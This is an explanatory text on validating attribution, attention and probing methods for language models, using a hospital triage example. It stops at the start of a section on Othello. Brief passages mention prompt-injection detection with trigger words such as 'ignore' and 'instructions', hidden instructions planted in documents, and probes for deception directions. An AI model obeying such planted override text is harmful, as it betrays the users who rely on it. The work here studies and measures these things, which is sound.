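Some statements in a model's output depend little on the prompt. If the model adds that sepsis needs antibiotics within an hour, it probably learned this in training. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, consider the problem of tracing such statements to training documents largely unsolved. Existing methods estimate a document's influence mathematically, adapt Shapley values, or look for similar text. Madsen and colleagues built a tool that retrieves the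 training examples that the model represents most like its output, but they stress that this similarity doesn't establish causation. A document can resemble the sentence about antibiotics without having influenced it.

The corresponding deletion test is to remove the documents, retrain the model and see whether the statement becomes less probable. The linear datamodeling score originally served this purpose. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and check whether the attribution scores predict how the output varies between them. This is practical for small models, but training a large one even once can take months. Companies that sell language models also generally don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't choose documents to remove.

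## Testing attribution scores on inputs whose decisive words are known

Researchers can test an attribution method by making one word in the input decisive. They train or instruct a model so that the word determines the output, confirm that it does, and then check whether the method ranks that word first. A deletion test measures how the output changes when words are removed from the prompt, but it provides no independent record of which words the model relied on.

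### Planting a shortcut

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) set the pattern for these tests with two kinds of text classifier, BERT and the older LSTM network. They define a shortcut as a rule that a model learns from its training data but that would fail on slightly different data. They cite film-review classifiers that learned to largely ignore the text of any review containing a rating such as "7 / 10".

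They took ordinary datasets of film reviews and Wikipedia comments and made each 20 per cent larger by adding synthetic examples. A synthetic example was a real text with invented tokens inserted at random positions and a label that depended only on those tokens. They used three rules:

- Single token: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: the same tokens determine the label, but only if a further special token is also present.
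- Ordered pair: both tokens appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

For the rules that need more than one token, they also scattered single tokens through some of the real examples without changing the labels, so a model couldn't treat the mere presence of a strange token as a signal.

To confirm that the shortcut worked, the researchers also trained models on the original data, then tested both sets of models on texts that all contained the shortcut. The models that had seen it in training were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time. Those that hadn't were right 50 per cent of the time, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. Training with the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the models could still do their normal task.

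### Precision at k and its random baseline

The usual score is precision at k, where k is the number of planted words:

precision at k = (planted words among the top k) / k, averaged over the test inputs

The triage model writes "urgent" whenever a note contains "Bay 4". With those two words added, the note about the 71-year-old woman has 31 words. If a method ranks "4" first, "Sepsis" second and "Bay" ninth, its precision at 2 is 1/2, because only one of its top two words is decisive. If it ranks both decisive words in its top two for each of two other notes and neither for a fourth, its precision over the four notes is (1 + 2 + 2 + 0) / (4 × 2) = 0.625.

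A random ranking of M words, k of them planted, has an expected precision of k / M, which is 2/31 or about 0.065 here. Bastings and colleagues also report how far down the ranking a reader must go to find every planted word. In the first note this takes nine words, whereas a random ranking would take k(M + 1)/(k + 1), or about 21, on average. This second measure distinguishes a method that ranks a planted word just below the cutoff from one that ranks it much lower.

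Several of the most popular configurations of attribution methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Results depended on details such as whether a gradient method starts from the model's raw score or from the probability, and how it reduces the many numbers in a token's gradient to one. A validation of "integrated gradients" therefore applies only to the version that the researchers tested.

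### Code words in a triage note

A researcher can put a planted rule in a model's instructions to avoid the expense of training a large model for every rule. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gave models a routine triage note and told them to rate it "immediate" if it contained a code word such as "velvet". These were "decision models", which their developers built from a generative language model. They return probabilities over a fixed list of options in one pass and write no free text.

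The probability of "immediate" was below 0.02 without the code word and about 0.98 with it. Deleting the code word brought the probability below 0.01. The smallest model followed only 34 per cent of the rules. Delaunay therefore scored the attribution methods only on cases where the model had followed the rule, because otherwise the code word could not serve as the known answer.

The methods were leave-one-out, LIME, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from up to 512 subsets of the note's words. This is their precision over four models, with k equal to the number of active code words:

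| Rule for "immediate" | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Either of two, both present | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Any of three, all present | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 0.405 |
| Both of two | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.231 |
| One code word, plus a decoy | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Every method finds the code word when there is only one. Leave-one-out does worse when there are several and any one would suffice, because the others still produce the output after one is removed. It gave zero to both sentences about the fever for the same reason. The test counts every active code word as part of the right answer, which favors Shapley values because they divide credit among all the words that contribute.

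Two scores in the random column probably come from too few random draws. The random ranking scored 0 on one rule and 0.231 on another, although both rules involve two code words, and an expected precision can't be 0. Computing k / M for each note would have avoided the problem.

The same design works for generated text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a version of it when they planted hidden instructions in documents, because they knew which text had altered the response. For a long prompt, a test could put one decisive sentence among 97 irrelevant ones and check that the answer changes when that sentence changes. A random ranking would put the decisive sentence first about 1 per cent of the time. Its position has to vary between prompts, because otherwise a method that favours the end of a prompt could look accurate. The answer also shouldn't repeat the sentence's wording, or a search for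 matching words would find the sentence.

### Clinical flags and alarming distractors

Delaunay also ran a more realistic test with 300 synthetic triage notes. Each note contained one or two sentences with a clinical flag, such as dangerously low blood pressure, and two neutral sentences about the patient's history. A third of the notes also had a distractor, such as a sentence about worried relatives, which sounds urgent but is irrelevant to the patient's condition.

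The model was Tev1-0.8B, the smallest of the decision models, and the results cover only notes it classified correctly. With leave-one-out, 55 to 56 per cent of the top-ranked words fell in flag sentences, compared with 50 to 52 per cent for LIME, 48 to 49 per cent for KernelSHAP and a variant that uses log-odds, and about 33 per cent for a random ranking. In the notes with distractors, 12 to 19 per cent of the methods' top-ranked words fell in the distractor sentence, compared with about 25 per cent for a random ranking.

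All the methods beat chance, but it is hard to say how far they fell short, because 100 per cent isn't the right target. Every word in a flag sentence counts as a hit, but in "The patient has been seizing continuously for over five minutes", a good method should rank "seizing" high and "the" low. Counting whole sentences also makes the baseline much higher than for a code word.

A bigger problem is that Delaunay inserted the flags by template and did not check that they drove the output in each note. They seem to have mattered on average, since deleting a single flag word lowered the probability of the chosen option by 0.024, compared with 0.003 for a neutral word and almost no change for a distractor word. But an average doesn't show which words mattered in a particular note. In the note about the seizing patient, KernelSHAP gave its second-highest score to "emergency", from the opening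 mention of the emergency department. This counts as a miss under the test, but if the model did respond to "emergency", the error is in the reference standard.

### Scrambling the weights

Inputs whose decisive words are known show whether a method finds the right words. Another check, which takes less work, tests whether the method's scores depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the attribution heat maps each time. A heat map that barely changes cannot describe the trained model, because the randomized network has lost everything it learned.

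"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether explanations changed when a trained network's layers were scrambled. Plain gradient maps changed and so passed. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps however many layers were scrambled. Its maps resembled those of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any training. A second check used networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but not learn from. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where an explanation that stays the same after the shuffle cannot show how scans relate to diagnoses.

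The results for integrated gradients are harder to read, because they depend on how one measures change. After scrambling, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heat map. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero when they kept them. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose five words have these scores:

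| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 5 | −4 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Scrambled model | 5 | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

The sizes of the scores are identical, so the rank correlation of their absolute values is 1, but with the signs included it is exactly 0. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the input, so the input's pattern can remain in the sizes even when the gradients are meaningless. Which correlation matters depends on what users see. If a heat map shows only the strength of each score, users would see the same picture for both models, and for them the method has failed. If it uses different colours for words that count for and against the output, users would see the difference.

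A pass is also open to dispute. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, on images, every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to scrambling the weights. It suggests that this may be because random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A map may then change because of this noise rather than because the original map captured what the trained network had learned. Any formula that depends on the weights would also pass, even a useless one. The check is therefore a good way to reject a method, but it cannot validate one.

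### Why agreement between methods is not enough

When the decisive words are unknown, it can seem reasonable to run several methods and trust the words they agree on. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods in this way: SHAP, LIME, masking one token at a time, gradient times input, and attention times gradient. DeBERTa-v3 is a classifier rather than a generative model, and it chose one of five disease categories for each abstract.

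They took the 20 highest-scoring tokens from each method and computed the Jaccard index for each pair of methods, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.27, so two methods typically shared eight or nine of their 20 tokens. Two random sets of 20 from a 200-token abstract would share two on average, for an index of about 0.05. The methods overlap more than chance would produce, but they would still give a doctor quite different highlights. The average is rough because it covers only five abstracts, one per category.

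All five methods ranked "flap" among the top 20 words in an abstract about how children's nervous systems adapt after surgery to correct their speech. A flap is a piece of tissue that a surgeon moves, and few doctors would classify the abstract under diseases of the nervous system because of that word. The model may have relied on it anyway, or the methods may share a bias towards unusual words. The ranking ignored whether scores were positive or negative, so two methods count as agreeing on "flap" even if one scored it as evidence for the category and the other as evidence against it.

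Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues suggest using agreement between methods as a sign of an explanation's reliability. They found the least agreement (0.17) on the abstract from the vaguest category, where the model recognised only 6 per cent of the cases. Low agreement might help to flag inputs for closer inspection. But methods that make the same assumptions can agree on a wrong answer, and a method that disagrees with the rest can be right. In Delaunay's notes with three interchangeable code words, leave-one-out and LIME both missed more than a third of the words that KernelSHAP found, so a majority vote among the three could have discarded the right answer.

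### From planted cues to natural prompts

Planted cues are easy to find because a code word is rare, sits in one place and has a very large effect, unlike a model's tendency to rate elderly patients as slightly more urgent. Missing "velvet" is therefore strong evidence against a method, but finding it is only weak evidence that the method works on ordinary notes.

One of Delaunay's own results supports this. Clef-Flash-9B was among the models in the code-word test, where KernelSHAP had perfect precision. The same model was then tested on detecting real attempts to make a language model reveal a secret or disregard its instructions, with annotators' trigger words, such as "ignore" and "instructions", as the reference. Precision was 0.328 for leave-one-out, 0.228 for the log-odds variant of KernelSHAP and 0.087 for KernelSHAP itself. The order of the methods also reversed. But part of the drop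 may be due to the reference, because the model could have recognised an attack from other words.

A better reference uses natural inputs and checks that the supposed cause affects the model's answer. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) built one for six generative models that answer questions about images. They took X-rays on which experts had drawn a box around a finding and asked each model whether the finding was present. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and gave the same answer when the editor altered the rest of the image. This left 3,940 cases.

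None of the 11 existing attribution methods reliably found the experts' boxes. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, the best average overlap (the Jaccard index again, applied to areas) was 39, 14 and 23 per cent on the three datasets. Even the 39 per cent overstates how well that method located the boxes. Its regions covered 99.9 per cent of the boxes, but only 39 per cent of the marked area lay inside them, which suggests that it marked almost the entire image. Xiong and colleagues' own method, which blanks out one anatomical region at a time, reached 54, 15 and 33 per cent. It had some advantage because its list of regions came from one of the three datasets.

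These results concern areas of an image and may not hold for words, but the filter would also work for text. A researcher could collect real triage notes, replace a low blood pressure with a normal one, and keep the notes where this changes the model's answer but changing other details does not. The filter would exclude notes where several findings would each be enough to produce the answer. Xiong and colleagues also dropped every case that the model got wrong, because no expert's box shows what misled it. Those are often the cases that a hospital most needs explained, and for them the best test may still be a planted shortcut that leads the model to a wrong answer.

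## Testing whether attention weights explain an output

An attention weight measures how much one vector counts in a head's weighted sum. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how to test whether that sum affected the output.

### What a weight measures

With q for a head's query, kⱼ for the key at position j, vⱼ for the vector that the head takes from that position (its value vector) and d for the number of entries in a key,

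αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

head output = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

Suppose a head reads three tokens of the triage note: the marker that many models place at the start of a text, "92/54" (treated as one token) and "infection". If d is 4, each dot product is divided by 2 before the softmax:

| Token | q·k | Weight α | Value vector v | α × v | Length of α × v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 4 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 |
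| 92/54 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 8) | (0, 0.72) | 0.72 |
| infection | 2 | 0.24 | (1, 0) | (0.24, 0) | 0.24 |

The head's output is (0.31, 0.72). A heat map of the weights would leave the blood pressure token almost blank, although that token contributes more than twice as much to the output as the other two together.

In real models, value vectors vary widely in length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, tokens that receive little attention can have very long value vectors. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues took these lengths into account for BERT and found that its special tokens, which earlier studies had considered important, contributed little. A vector's length also doesn't determine its effect on the model's output. If later layers use only the first number of the head's output, the 0.72 from the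 blood pressure doesn't affect the model's output.

The start marker's high weight is also typical. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, so during training many heads learn to put the spare weight on the first token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the first token sometimes receives 20 to 50 per cent of all attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. The start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head adds very little when it attends to the marker. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the first token also carries global information that affects the output, so its weight may sometimes matter.

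Another problem is that attention weights refer to positions rather than words. By layer 20, the vector at "infection" may contain information from anything earlier in the note, including the temperature, so a high weight on that position could mean that the head is drawing on the temperature. Later layers can then amplify, ignore or cancel whatever the head adds.

### The dispute of 2019

The three 2019 papers that started this debate studied small models, mostly text classifiers. In these models, a network turns the text into vectors, one or two attention layers average them, and a final layer produces the answer.

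Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show why a model made its prediction. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. The main model was a bidirectional LSTM.

Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of word pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradient rankings and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out rankings. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 68 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the τ with gradients rose to about 0.65, which suggests that the mixing of information between positions largely caused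 the low agreement.

They then froze the rest of the model and changed the attention weights. Shuffling them at random often barely affected the output. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They found such substitutes for many texts, but hospital records that the model classed as diabetic were an exception. A few words probably decided those cases, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

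Substitute weights can be easy to find because different weights can give the same output. For example, if three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give an output of 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the attention output, which turns both sets into (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The resulting weights are unique, but they give a third of the total to a token whose value is 0, so uniqueness alone doesn't make them a good explanation.

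In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran the final layer. Zeroing the highest weight usually affected the output more than zeroing a random one, but it rarely changed the predicted class.

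They also removed weights one after another until the prediction changed. Ranking the weights by attention often took fewer removals than a random order, and ranking them by gradients took fewer still. In every model whose vectors mixed information from several words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without that mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

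Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model that computed them. A film review has 179 tokens on average, and the classifier reduces them to a single number, so if the weights can be chosen freely for each text, some choices will unsurprisingly leave that number unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter first gave every word the same weight, which barely lowered performance on two news datasets, and concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also retrained the model from eight random starting points, and the weights for some diabetes records varied widely from this change alone.

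They then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked, though the weights couldn't move as far as Jain and Wallace's results had suggested, except on one dataset of short film-review sentences. To check whether the new weights were as informative as the originals, Wiegreffe and Pinter used them to guide a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. Its performance is given here as F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1:

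| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't show that the LSTM's prediction for a particular text depended on those weights, which a faithful explanation would have to show. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly agree. They argue that attention can provide an explanation, though not necessarily the only one, and that alternative weights are not a problem if the explanation only has to be plausible. They say the alternatives should concern anyone who wants the one faithful explanation.

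These results don't transfer directly to generative models. Serrano and Smith point out that checking whether the predicted class changes is too coarse a test for a language model, because almost any modification might alter the next word. Measuring the log-probability of a fixed response avoids that problem.

### Many layers and many heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 attention maps for every token it writes. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes attention rollout as one way to combine them. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, then averages the result with an identity matrix to represent the part of the activation that bypasses attention. Multiplying the resulting matrices across layers gives the total weight along all routes. If the weight from the last position to "infection" is 0.5 in one layer, and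 the weight from "infection" to the temperature is 0.4 in the layer below, that route adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to the temperature's total.

Rollout therefore accounts for some of the mixing between positions. But it uses only attention weights, so in the three-token example it would give the start marker the most credit. It also ignores the feed-forward parts of the model.

Another approach is to disable one head at a time and measure what changes. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists a study that masked heads in two summarisation models to examine how they select content. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of test on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It scores each head by the average weight it gives the start marker, and compares this score with how much disabling the head changes the model's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice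 exam.

Such a test can show that a head matters, but an attention map is used to support the narrower claim that particular connections matter. To test whether a head used "infection", one would set only the head's weight on that word's position to zero and rescale its other weights, as Serrano and Smith did in their classifiers. A small effect is hard to interpret in a large model because of redundancy and self-repair.

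Heads that copy text from the prompt are easier to check. Suppose a model writes "BP 92/54" in a summary, and just before it writes the reading, a head puts most of its weight on "92/54" in the note. If the head is copying the reading, changing it in the note should change what the model writes, and blocking the head's attention to it should make the correct reading less probable. Even if both happen, the head's attention explains only where the reading came from, not why the model mentioned it.

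### Learning which heads predict an effect

The uneven usefulness of heads may explain why average attention identified influential sentences well in one model and badly in another when Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite. In a follow-up, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give every head its own coefficient. Their method, AT2, scores a part s of the prompt as

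score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the weight that head h puts on the tokens of s, added up over those tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. The sum covers every head in every layer. Suppose there are only two heads:

| | Weight on vital signs | Weight on "Sepsis screen sent" | Coefficient θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Head B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Average attention puts the vital signs first, at 0.35 against 0.30. With the coefficients, the screen scores 1.01 and the vital signs 0.26.

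AT2 learns the coefficients from measured deletions:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's responses to them.
2. For each prompt, delete a random half of the tokens on average and record the probability of the original response. Do this 32 times. (AT2 "deletes" a token by preventing every head from attending to it.)
3. Start with equal coefficients, which is the same as average attention.
4. Adjust them until the total score of the remaining tokens correlates as closely as possible with the log-odds of the response.

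After that, explaining a new response requires no deletions.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 400 examples from each dataset to compare AT2 with average attention, gradient sizes, and ContextCite's method of fitting a new regression to each response, with 32 to 256 deletions per response. With Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, they attributed summaries and answers to the prompt. With a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, they also attributed final answers to the model's preceding reasoning. They evaluated each method by its linear datamodeling score and by the fall in log-probability after deleting the five parts it scored highest.

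AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients on both measures. It performed about as well as the separate regressions did when they used many deletions, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients trained on a general dataset worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Fitting a separate regression to each response sentence takes at least 32 runs for similar accuracy, so AT2 takes less computation overall after about 2,000 sentences. Applying AT2 takes less than half as long as a single forward pass, even when the software has to recompute attention weights it didn't save. In a test on questions that require facts from two passages, keeping only the passages AT2 ranked highest improved the model's answers more than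 selecting passages by average attention or by a regression with 32 deletions.

An AT2 score predicts how deleting a piece of text from the prompt will affect the model's output, which a raw attention weight does not. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can check the prediction by deleting the text. This check doesn't show which heads affect the output, because a head can get a large coefficient if its weights tend to fall on influential words, even if disabling that head would change nothing.

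Like other additive methods, AT2 can't represent redundancy between sentences. Another limit, noted by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, is that a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to evidence for both words, whichever it writes.

The fall in log-probability and the linear datamodeling score may also overrate AT2, which learns from deletions. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that both measures tend to give higher scores to methods based on leaving text out. On MS MARCO, a dataset of search questions, ContextCite had a linear datamodeling score of 0.83 with Llama 3 8B, while TokenShapley had only 0.16. A measure that controls what the model already knows ranked the methods differently, especially on two Qwen models. The comparison didn't include AT2.

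### Deciding whether to show an attention map

Before a hospital shows nurses an attention map as an explanation, its developers could test it as follows:

1. State what the map is supposed to show, and choose the heads, layers and averaging rule before looking at any results. With 1,024 heads to choose from, one of them will probably highlight whatever the developers hope to see.
2. Multiply the weights by the lengths of the value vectors. If the ranking changes a lot, or the start marker and punctuation dominate the original map, the raw weights are misleading.
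3. Set the highlighted weights to zero in the chosen heads, rescale the others, and measure the fall in the log-probability of the response. Repeat with the same number of randomly chosen weights. If the falls are similar, there is no evidence that the output depended on those connections.
4. Delete the highlighted text from the prompt, and compare the effect with that of deleting random text of the same length and the text that gradients rank highest.
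5. Repeat this on several hundred notes from the hospital, with a pass mark fixed in advance, and again whenever the model changes.

A map that passes steps 3 and 4 can reasonably be shown as evidence of which text the model used and one route by which that text affected the output. A map that passes only step 4 is still useful for predicting which text matters, but it shouldn't be labelled as showing that the model "looked at" those words to reach its answer. If a map passes only step 3, the connections matter but the highlighted words may not, since those positions could be carrying information from elsewhere in the note. A map that fails both steps shouldn't be shown as an explanation, even if doctors find its highlights sensible.

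## Testing whether a probe finds information the model uses

An attention weight shows which position a head draws on, but not what information that position holds. Probing is an attempt to read that information from the position's activation.

### Training a probe

To build the infection probe from the triage example, a researcher would:

1. Run the language model on several thousand notes and save the activation at layer 15 and the last token of each note.
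2. Label each note "infection" or "no infection" from the patient's final diagnosis.
3. Fit a classifier on most of the notes.
4. Measure its accuracy on the rest.

A linear probe computes

P(infection) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, and fitting the probe means choosing the vector w and the number b that make the labels most probable. The language model doesn't change. The further an activation lies in the direction of w, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the patient having an infection. The researcher has to name the property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds its features without labels.

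An accuracy of 94 per cent might support the claim that the activations contain the information, that it is easy to read from them, or that the model uses it. The first claim is weak. Activations can't contain more information about the infection than the note does, but they can easily contain nearly as much, because the model has just processed the note. A powerful enough probe could then make the diagnosis itself, as a doctor would from the note.

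### Is the information easy to read?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy might come from the probe itself. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags. If "ran" drew tag 17, the right answer was 17 wherever "ran" appeared. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

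selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, can also rank layers differently from accuracy alone. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word,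 which helps with both the real and control tasks.

The control has a weakness, because high accuracy on it can come from the activations as well as from the probe. The tags are random, but they depend on the word, and the activations may encode the word very clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, although other tests suggested that it added little of its own.

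A control should also account for the shortcut a probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of thought would succeed. Early activations succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, with an AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

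A different comparison asks how well one could predict the property without the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, sets a probe's score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's experiments, small models learned to combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information, not because the models' representation had got worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the range between them that the probe recovered rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. Garg also rechecked four well-known claims, that language models represent geography, the board in a game of Othello, truth, and the demographics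 of their users. Some held up against a floor computed from the input text, but the text alone largely explained others.

### Cues in the data

Even a highly selective linear probe can read the wrong thing if the notes contain a cue that goes along with the label.

| Problem | Triage example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Label leakage | Some notes include "antibiotics started", which staff added after the diagnosis | Train a word-count classifier on the same notes. If it matches the probe, remove the phrase from the notes and retrain both |
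| Topic cues | Most infection notes come from a chest clinic and most others from a fracture clinic | Train on some clinics and test on another where both labels are common |
| Unbalanced data | Nine patients in ten have no infection, so a probe that always answers "no infection" is 90 per cent accurate | Compare with the most common answer, and report accuracy for each label separately |
| Repeated material | The same patient's notes are in both the training and the test set | Split the data by patient |
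| Choosing the best layer | The researcher tries 32 layers and reports the highest test score | Choose the layer on separate notes |

When one label is much more common than the others, accuracy can make the weaker of two probe results look better. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT. Accuracy was 93.5 per cent for recognising names of people, places and organisations, and 76.0 per cent for recognising grammatical relations. But always giving the most common label would score 86.1 per cent on names and only 11.4 per cent on grammatical relations.

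### Removing what the probe reads

Elazar and colleagues then tested whether BERT uses these properties to predict words. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured its accuracy. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

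Before any removal, word prediction was about 94 per cent accurate. (It was this high because BERT could see the word it had to predict.)

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
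| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Removing part-of-speech information hurt the model's predictions far more than removing random directions did, so the predictions depended on something in the directions that carried that information. A probe could also detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not hurt the predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt the predictions, though six is a small sample.

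The last row shows the largest effect but is the hardest to interpret, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and removing that many at random was nearly as destructive. The phrase result is also specific to the setting. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5.

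Many researchers remove only one direction, the one the probe found:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this fails with an activation that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads the first number, the removal leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. When the later layers read the first number, the model fails even though the information is still there. When they read the second, nothing changes, even if the model can't do the task without y.

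In every case that Jiang checked, a new probe recovered the original accuracy after one direction was removed. Most of these cases involved small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far. On two of the tasks, removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent, which would suggest that they hardly used the property. Removing directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues did, eliminated between 78 and 98 per cent of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Removing random directions eliminated less than 4 per cent.

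Anyone who removes a direction should therefore train a new probe afterwards, which takes little work. Larger models may need many removals. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found 20 to nearly 100 directions encoding deception in models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Even complete removal eliminates only the information a linear probe can read. In one of Jiang's runs, no linear probe could find the property any longer, but the network solved the task as well as before, possibly by using a nonlinear form of the same information.

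### The Othello board

Removing information shows only that the model got worse. A more specific test edits the activations to change the probe's prediction, then checks whether the model's output changes to match. The best-known example uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour.

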